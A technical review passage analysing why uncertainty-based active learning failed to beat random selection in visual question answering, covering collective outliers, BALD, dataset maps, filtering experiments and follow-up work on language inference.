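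With half of VQA-2 as the seed set, the active rules did relatively better but still did not outperform random choice. Labelling the entire second half, another 200,000 questions, raised validation accuracy by only 2 per cent. Since every rule starts and finishes with the same labels, this small gain left little room for any of them to outperform random choice in between, so the tie at this seed size is weak evidence against active selection.

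The researchers took the 2 per cent gain as a hint that something was wrong with the data, but ordinary diminishing returns could explain much of why it was so small. Lin and Parikh had found that accuracy on the first version of the dataset rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training data, so doubling the data would add $12 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 3.6$ points. A gain of 2 is lower, but the models and the dataset were different, and returns usually shrink as a dataset grows.

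Karamcheti and colleagues cite Lin and Parikh as an earlier case of active learning struggling to beat random choice. That description fits Lin and Parikh's runs with small seed sets, but their main result was a saving of 19 per cent on nearly the same dataset that Karamcheti and colleagues used. Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Lin and Parikh chose 2,000 questions at a time rather than 40,000, so their model could adjust its picks twenty times as often. They averaged over 50 samples of the model's parameters rather than 10. They also allowed only the 1,000 most common answers, which probably excluded many of the odder questions. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

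### What the rules picked

To find out why the rules failed, the researchers later drew dataset maps by training a model on the whole pool with every label revealed. On the BUTD map of VQA-2, 25 to 30 per cent of the items (100,000 to 120,000 questions in a pool of 400,000) lie in the bottom-left corner, where map confidence and variability are both low.

They then sorted the items into four buckets by map confidence and checked which buckets each rule had drawn from in each round.

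| Bucket | Map confidence |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 or more |
| Medium | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Impossible | below 0.25 |

Random choice drew from each bucket in proportion to its size in every round. Least confidence and BALD selected a large share of "impossible" items in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only when the impossible ones ran low. This is the paper's most direct evidence that unlearnable items use up the labeling budget. Active learning is supposed to help most early, when labels are few, but many of these methods' early selections were questions that the model never learned to answer well, even with every label in the pool.

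"Impossible" is too strong a name for the bucket. A uniform guess over the 3,130 possible answers would give the correct one a probability of about 0.0003, so a model with a map confidence of 0.20 on an item has learnt a good deal about it. It may even have ranked the correct answer first in many epochs. Underspecified questions can also land in this bucket. If a picture shows a person wearing a hat, a coat, a scarf, boots and gloves, and the dataset accepts only "coat", a model that spreads its probability evenly over the five correct answers has a confidence of 0.20. The buckets also ignore variability, so they are not the same as the bottom-left corner of the map.

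This matters particularly for BALD, because the paper describes its picks as generally low in confidence but high in variance, and places them in the lower middle and lower right of the map. Such items are hard, but the model's predictions on them change during training, unlike those on the items in the corner that it hardly learns.

### Collective outliers

Swayamdipta and colleagues found many labelling errors among the hard-to-learn items in their text datasets. Karamcheti and colleagues reject that explanation for visual question answering, arguing that labelling errors there are too rare to fill a quarter of the map. They give no error rate, but they examined the items and found that the hard ones fell into recognisable types.

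They call these types collective outliers, a term from data mining. A global outlier is a single item unlike everything else, often the result of a labelling mistake. Collective outliers resemble one another but differ as a group from the rest of the data. Any one of them may look unremarkable because many others are like it. In a task as open-ended as visual question answering, each group tends to be a smaller problem within the larger one.

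In VQA-2 the researchers describe two groups of questions. Some require the model to read, as in "What is the first word on the black car?" Others require knowledge that is not in the picture, as in "What is the symbol on the hood often associated with?" To answer that, a model has to recognise a car maker's badge and know what people associate with it. The two groups in GQA are underspecified questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things, and questions that chain together more steps than the models could follow. For one of the multi-step questions, a model has to find the vehicle driving down a road that is identified only by a box at its side.

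The four groups have little in common except that these models failed on them. The shelf question has an arbitrary label, while the lettering questions have clear answers that the models of the time could not read. (Whether current models can answer such questions comes up in the discussion of when hard items help.)

To check the diagnosis, the researchers took 100 random hard-to-learn items from each of the two datasets. All 100 items from each dataset fit one of the two groups described for it, which would be unlikely if more than about 3 per cent of that dataset's hard items were exceptions. However, the paper does not give the share of easy items that would also fit the descriptions, and "requires outside knowledge" could describe a great many questions. When Swayamdipta and colleagues checked for labelling errors, they mixed in unflagged items and hid which were which. A similar check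 here would have shown how well the groups separate hard items from easy ones.

### Removing half the pool

If collective outliers cancel the benefit of active learning, removing them from the pool should restore it. To test this, the researchers multiplied each item's map confidence by its variability and removed the items with the lowest products. They then reran active learning on the remaining items. They did this three times, removing 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the pool.

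Removing more of the pool improved the active rules' performance relative to random choice. The paper reports that active learning was two to three times as sample-efficient as random choice when half the pool was removed. The improvement was smaller with 25 per cent removed and smallest with 10 per cent.

*Why Active Learning Fails*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives label counts for one of these runs, in which least confidence chose VQA-2 questions for the BUTD model. To reach 50 per cent accuracy, the model needed 120,000 labels with the full pool, 100,000 after the first cut, 70,000 after the second and 50,000 after the third. With random choice, the model did at least as well on the full pool as it did with least confidence, and it needed 70,000 labels on the halved pool.

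By these figures, least confidence was 1.4 times as efficient as random choice at that accuracy, not two or three times. The larger multiple may apply at other accuracies, or it may count only the labels added after the seed set. For instance, if the seed set was still 40,000 questions, least confidence needed 10,000 more labels and random choice needed 30,000 more, a factor of three.

If random choice needed about 120,000 labels on the full pool, removing the outliers saved it 50,000, while least confidence saved 70,000. Most of the benefit therefore came from the better pool and was available to random choice too. Only the remaining 20,000 labels bear on active learning.

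### Did the outliers cause the failure?

The removal experiment is the paper's main causal evidence, but the filter is its weak point. The filter multiplies confidence by variability, so an item that is low on either measure gets a low value. This includes very easy items, which have almost no variability. Four invented items show the effect.

| Item | Map confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
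| Never learnt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Very easy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Low but unstable | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
| Ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.165 |

The filter discards the never-learnt item first, as intended. But it discards the very easy item next, well before the unstable one, even though the unstable one belongs to the "impossible" bucket. Variability has an upper limit at any given confidence, so the product of the two cannot exceed $\hat\mu\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}$, which peaks at about 0.32 when confidence is 0.75. The last items to be discarded are therefore those towards the upper right of the map, which the model can learn but is unsure about. Karamcheti and colleagues say active learning should concentrate on this region.

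The third cut also removed many items that were not outliers. It removed about 200,000 items, while the bottom-left corner contains only 100,000 to 120,000. The paper describes the removed half as mainly collective outliers, but even if the filter caught every one of them, they would make up only 50 to 60 per cent of it. Many of the other 80,000 to 100,000 items were probably very easy.

This does not mean the result is an artefact. Random choice wastes labels on easy items, so removing them from the pool should help it more than it helps least confidence. If so, the crude filter made the advantage of active selection look smaller than a cleaner one would have. However, the filter prevents us from inferring the size of the effect from the amount removed. The labels needed fell from 70,000 to 50,000 between the second and third cuts, and we cannot tell from this experiment whether removing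 the last outliers or removing the easy items caused the drop.

The paper does not report three runs that would have helped: one that removes items by low confidence alone, one that removes only very easy items, and one that removes the same number at random. The published code supports removal runs only on VQA-2, so the evidence that outliers caused the failure on GQA is limited to the map and the pattern of picks.

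The models were probably tested on the original validation set, outliers included. The paper describes removing items only from the pool, and the instructions that Karamcheti and colleagues published with the code do not mention filtering validation questions. Filtering the validation set as well would have raised accuracy by making the test easier, but it would have done so for both active selection and random choice, so it could not easily explain a gap between them.

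VQA-Sports and VQA-Food are harder to reconcile with the outlier account. Their maps show fewer hard-to-learn items, yet active selection failed on them too. Karamcheti and colleagues answer that the selection rules still favoured the hard items. On VQA-Sports, the rules picked items of medium to high difficulty, which according to the paper also hurt performance. This considerably widens the original claim, because items of medium difficulty are learnable. On VQA-Food, BALD picked items from all over the map. Such picks would resemble random choice, which would be enough to explain a tie with random selection even without outliers.

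Another, simpler explanation for the results on the two small datasets is that a seed set of 400 or 500 questions may have been too small for the model's uncertainty to be informative. Lin and Parikh found that active selection needed 30,000 to 50,000 labels before it outperformed random choice, and these pools contain 5,000 and 4,000 questions in total, though the threshold is presumably lower with only 20 possible answers.

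Lin and Parikh's 19 per cent saving over random choice is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's account. They acquired 100,000 labels after the seed set. If VQA-2 contains at least that many unlearnable questions, and uncertainty scores pick them first, nearly all of those labels should have been useless, and active selection should have done much worse than random choice. Either the restriction to common answers had removed most of the outliers, or small batches and better uncertainty estimates kept the selection rules from choosing them, or the outliers do less damage than the 2021 paper assumes.

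Collective outliers seem to have been one cause of active learning's failure on VQA-2, and perhaps the largest. The pattern of early picks and the removal experiment both support this. But one set of removal runs on one dataset is not enough to show that collective outliers are responsible for the failure of active learning in visual question answering generally. Karamcheti and colleagues also expect collective outliers to be common in text tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. They did not test this, but others have since repeated the experiment on text, and their results are covered in the discussion of when hard items harm training.

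The researchers call the removal of outliers only an analytical tool, and point out that people who deploy these systems will keep meeting them.

### Later work on the same task

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Modal Entropy based Active Learning for Visual Question Answering*, independently reached half of the same conclusion, finding that the existing active methods they tried performed similarly and gave no significant improvement over random choice. They used the full VQA-2 training set with a random seed set of 40,000 and batches of 40,000, almost the same setup as Karamcheti and colleagues. They left out BALD and core-set selection, which they considered too slow or already outperformed by newer methods.

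Their own rule did beat random choice, with every outlier still in the pool. They attached two small extra classifiers to the model, one that sees only the picture and one that sees only the question, and scored each item mainly by how uncertain these two are. The reasoning runs through mutual information. If $A$ is the answer, $V$ the picture and $Q$ the question, then

$$H(A \mid Q) = I(A; V \mid Q) + H(A \mid V, Q).$$

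The uncertainty of the question-only classifier, on the left, is the sum of how much the picture contributes to the answer and how uncertain the full model remains after seeing both picture and question. Kim and colleagues want both terms of the sum to be high. They also add a term for how much the two classifiers disagree, and find that adding the full model's entropy helps a little more.

Nothing in the formula keeps unlearnable items out. From the question alone, "What is the word on the wall?" could have almost any answer, so it should score near the top. If the rule works anyway, outliers in the pool do not make every uncertainty-based score fail. Kim and colleagues report that it beat the other methods by a large margin, but they set the weights of its terms by an extensive search, which someone buying labels for a new task could not afford. Almost any rule would also look good in one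 of their headline comparisons, 63.31 per cent accuracy with 400,000 labels against 63.52 with the full 440,000, because the later labels in this dataset add so little.

Work on newer models has turned to improving the uncertainty estimates. In *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, Lakshmi Narayanan and Machireddy (2025) add a term to the training objective that pushes a model's predicted probabilities closer to how often it is right. They report that selection by the resulting uncertainty can match or exceed more complex methods that compare items by their features, with much less computation. Better calibration should help where a model is unsure without good reason. It would not help with lettering that a model cannot read, because a well-calibrated model should be unsure about it, and uncertainty-based selection would still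 pick the question.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, asked instead whether questions that people are unsure about are worth training on. Ten people had answered each question in VQA-2 and said whether they were confident in their answer (yes, maybe or no). Lan and colleagues converted these ratings to numbers (0.99, 0.5 and 0.01), averaged them for each distinct answer and then across answers, and divided the questions into low, medium and high human uncertainty. They did the same for VizWiz, a set of about 25,000 questions that blind people asked about photos taken with their phones, such as when a product expires. They then fine-tuned recent vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.6, on equal-sized samples from each group.

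Lan and colleagues devised a measure that multiplies the usual accuracy of an answer by the confidence of the people who gave it. On this measure, models trained on the high-uncertainty questions did worst, and adding those questions to the other two groups lowered the score. If three of the ten people give a certain answer and all three say "maybe", a model that gives the same answer gets full marks on the standard measure and half marks on the new one. On the standard measure the differences between the groups were marginal, so the uncertain questions were nearly as useful for training as the others. The finding also covers only part of the problem, because people tend to be unsure about underspecified questions or blurred pictures but can easily read a clearly printed word on a wall.

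Lan and colleagues used this to build a selection method called HaDola. It starts from human labels for 5 per cent of the data, discards questions where the model's predictions differ too much from the human pattern for low- and medium-uncertainty questions, and has the model label the rest. Replacing the selection steps with random samples lowered the score on their measure by 3.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. Replacing the model's own answers with human labels also lowered the score, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. With models this capable, more human labels of the usual kind may not be worth buying for these datasets.

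HaDola also outscored least-confidence selection as Karamcheti and colleagues used it. The comparison lacks a plain random baseline with the same number of human labels, so it does not show whether least confidence still fails to beat random choice on models of this generation.

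## Why uncertainty and disagreement scores favour items that cannot be learned

An acquisition function scores an item before anyone has labelled it, so the score can reflect how uncertain the model is but not how much it would learn from the label. The two usually go together, but they diverge when the label is partly random or wrong, when predicting it takes an ability the model lacks, or when the item has little to do with the task. Each of these cases affects the scores differently.

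### Random and ambiguous labels

Suppose a model has two equally plausible versions, and each gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes".

| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 | Entropy of the average (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unsettled question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Settled question | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0 |

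For the unsettled question, one version of the model predicts 0.9 and the other predicts 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so BALD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Only BALD distinguishes this question from the random label, because an answer would show which version is right.

Houlsby and colleagues tested this with an artificial dataset that had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Selection by entropy did poorly on it, as did query-by-committee, an older method in which several versions of a model vote on each item and the item with the most evenly split vote is selected. The vote ignores how confident each version is. If one of two versions gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49, the vote is evenly split, although the BALD score is only about 0.0003 bits. On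 many of the real datasets in the same paper, entropy did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

Even an exact disagreement score can favour an item with random labels until the model has been trained on some of them. Suppose a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Before the first toss, BALD is 0.28 bits, because some versions of the model give heads a high probability and others a low one. After ten tosses that split evenly between heads and tails it is 0.058 bits, and after a hundred it is 0.007. The entropy of the prediction is 1 bit at all three points. Selection by BALD would therefore request some labels for the coin and then stop, while selection by entropy would keep requesting them.

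An ambiguous question such as "What is the person wearing?" is more complicated than a coin, because each photograph is different. The disagreement falls quickly only if the model can apply what it has learned about the ambiguity of one question to the next, which it may not be able to do with few labels. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes BALD's errors on small samples to a related problem. Computing the score requires simulating the label with the current model, which does this badly when it has little data.

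### Approximate disagreement

Nobody can list every plausible version of a large neural network, so in practice people use a handful of dropout passes or separately trained networks instead. Karamcheti and colleagues used ten dropout passes. This approximation can bring items with random labels back into the selection in two ways.

Sampling error is one reason some items get inflated BALD scores. BALD depends on how much predictions vary between passes, and ten passes give only a rough estimate of that variation. If the variation is normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from ten passes is about 47 per cent of the true variance. Selection takes the highest scores out of hundreds of thousands, so it favours items whose disagreement happens to be overestimated.

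More passes would fix that, but not the other problem. Dropout passes differ because different units are off, whether or not more data would bring them into agreement. This variation especially raises the score of an item with a random label. Suppose dropout moves a network's logit (its raw score for "yes") up or down by 0.6 on every item. If the network usually predicts 0.5, as it would for a random label, the passes give about 0.65 and 0.35, and BALD is 0.062 bits. If it usually predicts 0.97, the passes give 0.98 and 0.95, and BALD is 0.0075 bits. The item with the random label scores about eight times as high as the one the network predicts confidently, although dropout moves the logit by the same amount on both.

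An item's BALD score also cannot exceed its entropy, because BALD is the entropy of the average prediction minus a quantity that is never negative. Only items with high entropy can therefore have a high BALD score, so some overlap between the items the two scores select is unavoidable. This alone does not explain the 83 per cent overlap that Lin and Parikh found in visual question answering.

Training several networks separately does not guarantee a better estimate. Young proved that their disagreement can be far too low or far too high, depending on how they were trained. In one experiment, Young trained eight small networks on many instances of a noisy version of the hidden coin-flip problem, in which the coin set the probability of a particular label to 0.9 or 0.1. The true disagreement is 0.53 bits, as for the unsettled question in the table. The networks' disagreement was about 0.33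 bits early in training and had fallen to 0.0005 by the end. Every network had learned to predict 0.5, the best single guess, so they agreed almost completely even though the question was still open.

The opposite error appears when a model has more parameters than data points. Young trained linear models with 60 parameters on 20 data points, which leaves 40 directions in which the parameters can vary without affecting the fit. Each model keeps its random starting values in those directions. The ensemble's disagreement about a new item therefore depends on the spread of the starting values, and doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions. These results do not carry over directly to dropout, but they show that disagreement between trained networks can reflect the training procedure more than what the data leave undetermined.

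### Abilities the model lacks

If a model cannot read text in images, the question "What is the word on the wall?" gets a high entropy score, and more labels hardly lower it. At best, the model learns which words are common in photographs.

The effect on BALD is harder to predict. If the odds of each common word were the same in every version of the model, BALD would be close to zero, as it is for a coin known to be fair. Lin and Parikh therefore expected BALD to skip questions beyond their model's capacity.

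Memorisation is one likely reason it did not. A large network can fit the answers to individual lettering questions without learning to read, and what it has memorised affects its guesses on new ones. Suppose one dropout pass gives "stop" 0.8, "exit" 0.1 and a third word 0.1, and another pass swaps the probabilities of "stop" and "exit". BALD is then about 0.45 bits, nearly as much as for the unsettled question. Training on another thousand lettering questions might only change which words the passes disagree about.

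Karamcheti and colleagues attribute BALD's picks to the high variance of such questions on their dataset maps. However, the maps measure variance between training epochs, which is only loosely related to variance between dropout passes, so they do not directly confirm the explanation.

Entropy and BALD also tend to favour open-ended questions, as Lin and Parikh observed, because these questions have more possible answers. A yes-or-no question can have at most 1 bit of entropy, while a question with 3,130 possible answers can have up to 11.6. With ten passes, BALD can reach at most 3.3 bits on the open-ended question and 1 bit on the yes-or-no question. This worsens the problem in VQA-2, where the questions that require reading or outside knowledge are mostly open-ended.

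### Wrong labels

A wrong label cannot raise an item's score, because the score is computed before the label is revealed. If the settled question in the table is wrongly labelled "no" in the dataset, uncertainty sampling skips it just as it would if the label were right, even though the item would sit near the bottom of a dataset map.

Not all hard-to-learn items, therefore, use up the labelling budget. A region of the map full of plain labelling errors would harm active learning less than an equally large region of questions about lettering. This is one more reason to doubt that labelling errors caused the failure on VQA-2.

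Uncertainty sampling does pick wrongly labelled items when the items are also confusing. People make more mistakes on blurred pictures and oddly worded questions, and models tend to give uncertain predictions on many of the same items. A wrong label can also affect later selections. If the seed set contains a picture of a heron labelled "dog", the model's predictions for other herons may become less certain, and uncertainty sampling may then pick several of them. This corrects itself if the new labels are right.

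### Items with little bearing on the task

Some items have labels that are correct and easy to learn but do not improve the predictions people need. These items are not strictly unlearnable, but they use up the labelling budget in the same way. BALD is prone to choosing them because it measures information about a model's parameters, whereas people usually want good predictions on a particular kind of input. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) sets out this argument in detail.

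In a linear model with few parameters, learning the parameters improves predictions everywhere. But a neural network can have many redundant parameters, and a more flexible model can have infinitely many, so a label may reveal a lot about the parameters without changing any prediction that somebody needs.

The example uses a Gaussian process, a model that treats an unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are similar. The covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, which is 1 when the inputs coincide and close to 0 when they are several units apart. Each label is the function's value plus random noise with variance 1. The aim is to predict the function between 0 and 1, but the labels come from the $M$ inputs $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$.

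When $M$ is large, these inputs are so far apart that their labels are practically independent. Each label has variance 2, half from the function and half from the noise. For normally distributed quantities, the information about the function in one label is half the logarithm of the ratio of total variance to noise variance, or $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits. The labels together give

$$\mathrm{BALD} \approx \frac{M}{2} \text{ bits},$$

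which grows without limit. Meanwhile the input closest to the target interval is at least $M-1$ away, so its covariance with any value of interest is at most $\exp(-(M-1)^2)$. With $M = 10$, the ten labels give about 5 bits about the function, but the largest relevant covariance is about $10^{-35}$. As $M$ grows, BALD goes to infinity and the information about the wanted prediction goes to zero.

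Young derived an exact expression for what is missing. Let $J$ be the unknown that the model is trying to learn, $y$ the label on offer and $y^*$ the answer one wants to predict. Given the data so far, the label reduces the epistemic uncertainty about $y^*$ by

$$I(J; y) - I(J; y \mid y^*).$$

With the parameters as $J$, BALD is the term on the left. It leaves out the other term, which is the information that $y$ would still give about $J$ to somebody who already knew $y^*$. If a label concerns a part of $J$ unrelated to $y^*$, knowing $y^*$ makes no difference, so the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. This happens in the Gaussian-process example.

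### Larger pools, worse picks

If the pool contains inputs at 10, 20 and 30, BALD will select them even when the task is to predict a function only for inputs between 0 and 1, a task for which nobody would deliberately buy those labels. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) shows a one-dimensional case in which the BALD score rises with distance from the data, so its maximum lies at plus or minus infinity. The only limit on how far out BALD selects is then the most extreme item in the pool, and adding items can only extend that limit or leave it unchanged.

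Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on a simple two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs. They drew the pool and the test items from the same distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. They started with two labelled points per class, selected more until they had 50 labels, and repeated this 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy with BALD got worse as the pool grew, and with 100,000 items BALD did far worse than random selection.

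The other explanations do not fit this failure well. The labels had almost no noise except near the boundary, so the distant points BALD preferred mostly had clear and correct labels. The researchers estimated BALD from 5,000 samples of the model rather than ten, so sampling error should be small, although the model itself was an approximation. There was also no mismatch between pool and test items, which came from the same distribution.

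The larger pool extended further from the centre. For this distribution, the chance of a point lying more than a distance $r$ from the centre falls roughly as $r^{-5}$ when $r$ is large, so the most distant point in a pool a thousand times larger is about $1000^{1/5} \approx 4$ times as far out. Pool size does not affect a random baseline, because a random draw is equally typical in a pool of any size.

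This is a problem for the usual argument for active learning, which is strongest when unlabelled data are plentiful. Scraping more of the internet adds useful items to the pool but also odd ones, and BALD does not measure how closely any of them resemble the data the model will be used on.

BALD did better in the earlier artificial tests by Houlsby and colleagues. One dataset had a block of uninformative points in a corner, far from the decision boundary, and BALD was among the best methods on every dataset they tried. The results may differ because a few labels are enough to resolve the uncertainty about a compact block, whereas points in the tail of a distribution are far from one another and from everything else, so each label resolves the uncertainty about only one point.

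BALD can still be useful even though it ignores the target inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which BALD led to better predictions than entropy, and describes it as often preferable to random choice. The paper explains that BALD tracks the short-run gain in knowledge of the parameters fairly well, and that active learning works one step at a time. The harm from ignoring the target inputs depends on how many odd items the pool contains.

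Bickford Smith and colleagues cite the failure on visual question answering as support for their argument, but it supports the argument only partly. Questions about lettering are relevant to VQA-2, since the validation questions include them, but the models could not learn to answer them. Even a selection rule given the exact test questions might choose questions about lettering, because it could overestimate the benefit of labelling them.

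### Early warnings about outliers

Roy and McCallum made the same complaint in 2001, a decade before BALD. In *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, they wrote that uncertainty sampling often fails because it selects outliers, whose labels do not help on most of the test data. They also objected that query-by-committee can use labels to rule out parameter settings that have no effect on the error rate, which is essentially the later argument against BALD. They cited a 1998 paper by McCallum and Kamal Nigam for examples of both methods picking outliers.

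They proposed estimating, for each candidate, how much labelling it would reduce the model's error on the rest of the pool, and choosing the candidate with the largest reduction. Kirsch and colleagues trace a similar idea further back, to David MacKay, who in 1992 proposed measuring the information a label gives about predictions instead of parameters.

Settles's warning about uncertain items unlike the rest of the data suggests preferring items that resemble many others in the pool, but this remedy depends on outliers being isolated, and collective outliers are not. VQA-2 contains so many questions about lettering that each has many neighbours, so a rule that favours typical items might select them. The early papers were right that an uncertain item can be a poor choice to label, but they described outliers as isolated, which does not fit outliers that make up a quarter of a dataset.

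### Why the same kind of item comes up again

Active learning is normally self-correcting. If a model is uncertain about zebras, the rule selects some of them for labelling. Training on those labels makes the model more certain about the remaining zebras, so their scores fall and the next batch is drawn from other items. This depends on each label lowering the scores of similar items, which doesn't happen when the model learns nothing general from the label.

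Suppose a pool contains 10,000 zebra questions and 10,000 lettering questions, all with an entropy of 3 bits, and people label them in batches of 1,000. The first batch takes 500 of each. After training, the entropy of the remaining zebra questions falls to 2 bits, while that of the lettering questions stays at 3. The 9,500 remaining lettering questions therefore fill the next nine and a half batches. By then people have supplied 10,500 labels, and the model has learned from 500 of them. Choosing the same number of questions at random would have provided about 5,250 useful labels.

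Scores in a real pool overlap more than this, so the effect is less extreme, but the items selected from VQA-2 followed the same pattern. The loop ends because items leave the pool once they are labelled, not because the model has improved.

For BALD the loop should be weaker, because disagreement between passes about a coin flip fades even though the outcome stays unpredictable. How much weaker depends on whether the passes converge, which they may not do in networks that memorise their training data.

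According to Karamcheti and colleagues, core-set selection suffers from its own "vicious cycle". The method picks items that are far from the labelled ones in the network's internal representation. Collective outliers look different from the rest of the data, so it picks some. If the network learns no useful representation of them, the remaining outliers still look unlike anything labelled, and the method picks more. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure the distances.

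### How good the other picks have to be

Active selection can still outperform random selection despite wasting some labels, if its other picks are good enough. Let $u$ be the share of the pool that is unlearnable, and suppose selection multiplies that share by $e$, so a fraction $eu$ of the selected items is unlearnable. Assume unlearnable items have no value. Let $v$ be the average value of a learnable item picked at random, and $w$ that of a learnable item picked by the acquisition function.

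A random batch of $B$ items is worth $B(1-u)v$, and a selected batch is worth $B(1-eu)w$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{w}{v} = \frac{1-u}{1-eu}.$$

In the VQA-2 pool, $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.30. With $u = 0.27$ and $e = 2$, the selected batch is 54 per cent unlearnable, and the ratio is $0.73/0.46 = 1.59$. For the rule to match random selection, each learnable item it picks must be worth 59 per cent more than a randomly chosen learnable item.

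| Unlearnable share of the pool | $e = 1.5$ | $e = 2$ | $e = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 27% | 1.23 | 1.59 | 3.84 |

When few items in the pool are unlearnable, even a strong preference for them does little harm. When 27 per cent are unlearnable, the harm rises steeply with $e$, and at $e = 1/0.27 \approx 3.7$ the batch contains no learnable items, so choosing better ones cannot compensate. If unlearnable labels also damage the model, the learnable items selected must be even more useful for the batch to match a random one. For example, if each unlearnable label sets the model back by a tenth of what a random learnable item adds, then at $e = 2$ the selected learnable items must be 1.65 times as useful as random learnable items, rather than 1.59 times.

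The condition also affects how to interpret a tie. On the full VQA-2 pool, active selection did about as well as random choice. If it picked more than its share of unlearnable items, its other picks must have been better than random ones, so uncertainty was useful among the questions the model could learn. As a rough check, least confidence had an advantage of about 1.4 over random choice on the halved pool, and with $u = 0.27$, an $e$ of about 1.8 would be enough to cancel an advantage of that size. The estimate is imprecise because the filter also removed easy items and the formula ignores the diminishing value of later labels.

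The factor $e$ also depends on how much of the pool people label. If they label a fraction $f$ of it, $e$ over all the picks so far cannot exceed $1/f$, because the rule cannot pick more unlearnable items than the pool contains. Once half the pool has labels, $e$ is at most 2, and once all of it does, $e$ is 1. It can be far larger when the budget is small and the pool is huge. In the experiment with 100,000 items and 50 labels, 50 unlearnable items, or 0.05 per cent of the pool, would have been enough to use up all the labels.

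## When hard items harm training and when they help

An unlearnable item wastes the money spent on labeling it, and it may also make the model worse. The evidence for harm is mixed. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found that a language model trained only on hard items learned nothing. But Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that the hardest third of a dataset made better training material than a random third. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in their labels, their tests and the amount of data they used.

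### A mixed pool of sentence pairs

Snijders and colleagues ran a similar experiment to the one on visual question answering, but on natural language inference, the task of classifying pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their pool held 60,000 pairs, 20,000 each from SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. The SNLI pairs describe everyday scenes. People wrote the ANLI pairs to fool an existing model, often with a long passage as the first text. A language model wrote the WANLI pairs, and people then revised and labelled them.

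The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a seed set of 500 pairs, then added 500 pairs per round for seven rounds, for a total of 4,000. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They tested random selection, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD, and discriminative active learning (DAL), which selects items to make the labelled set indistinguishable from the unlabelled pool. They evaluated the models on all three sources and on MNLI, a fourth dataset that was not in the pool.

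No strategy consistently beat random choice. This was also true when the pool came from one dataset at a time, where every strategy finished within about 1.2 points of random choice. On SNLI there was little to gain, because accuracy rose only slightly between 500 and 4,000 labels.

Dataset maps showed that dropout entropy and BALD picked more hard items than random choice did. Both strategies started with easy items here and moved towards hard ones, whereas in visual question answering hard items had filled the early batches. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a few hundred items is too poorly calibrated for its uncertainty to reflect difficulty. Their explanation fits the difference between the two studies, since the VQA-2 runs started with at least 40,000 labels.

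The researchers also trained a model on the whole pool and measured its entropy on the items each strategy had picked. Average entropy was 0.56 on the items picked by dropout entropy and 0.41 on those picked at random. This model had trained on the labels of all these items, so a large part of the uncertainty that got items picked by dropout entropy remained after they were labelled.

The maps probably understate how much of the pool was unlearnable for the models that selected items. Those models trained on at most 4,000 items, while the model used to make the maps trained on all 60,000. As the paper acknowledges, an item that looks easy on the maps may have been much harder for a model trained on so few.

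### How much did removing hard items help?

Snijders and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the hardest part of the pool. They removed the lowest-ranked 25 per cent of each source, using the filter from the visual question answering study, which also discards some very easy items. These are the accuracies with 4,000 labels, before and after the removal.

| Test set | Random choice | Dropout entropy | BALD | DAL |
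|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3 → 85.9 | 84.3 → 85.9 | 85.8 → 86.3 | 85.3 → 84.3 |
| ANLI | 37.9 → 37.8 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 36.1 → 36.9 | 37.3 → 37.8 |
| WANLI | 67.2 → 67.7 | 66.3 → 67.4 | 65.9 → 68.4 | 68.1 → 68.0 |
| MNLI | 74.4 → 74.2 | 75.6 → 77.8 | 74.3 → 75.8 | 76.6 → 74.6 |

According to the abstract, the strategies "recover and outperform random baselines" once the outliers are removed. "Recover" is accurate if it means catching up with random selection. On the three datasets that supplied the pool, dropout entropy and BALD ended between 0.9 points below random selection and 0.8 points above it, and most of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds.

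The word "outperform" depends mainly on dropout entropy's result on MNLI, where it finished 3.6 points ahead of random choice. The paper gives spreads of 1.3 and 2.3 points for these two averages. If those are standard deviations over five seeds, as in a related table, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, and the lead is probably real. But dropout entropy was already 1.2 points ahead before the removal, so the removal widened the lead by 2.4 points. That increase has a standard error of about 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

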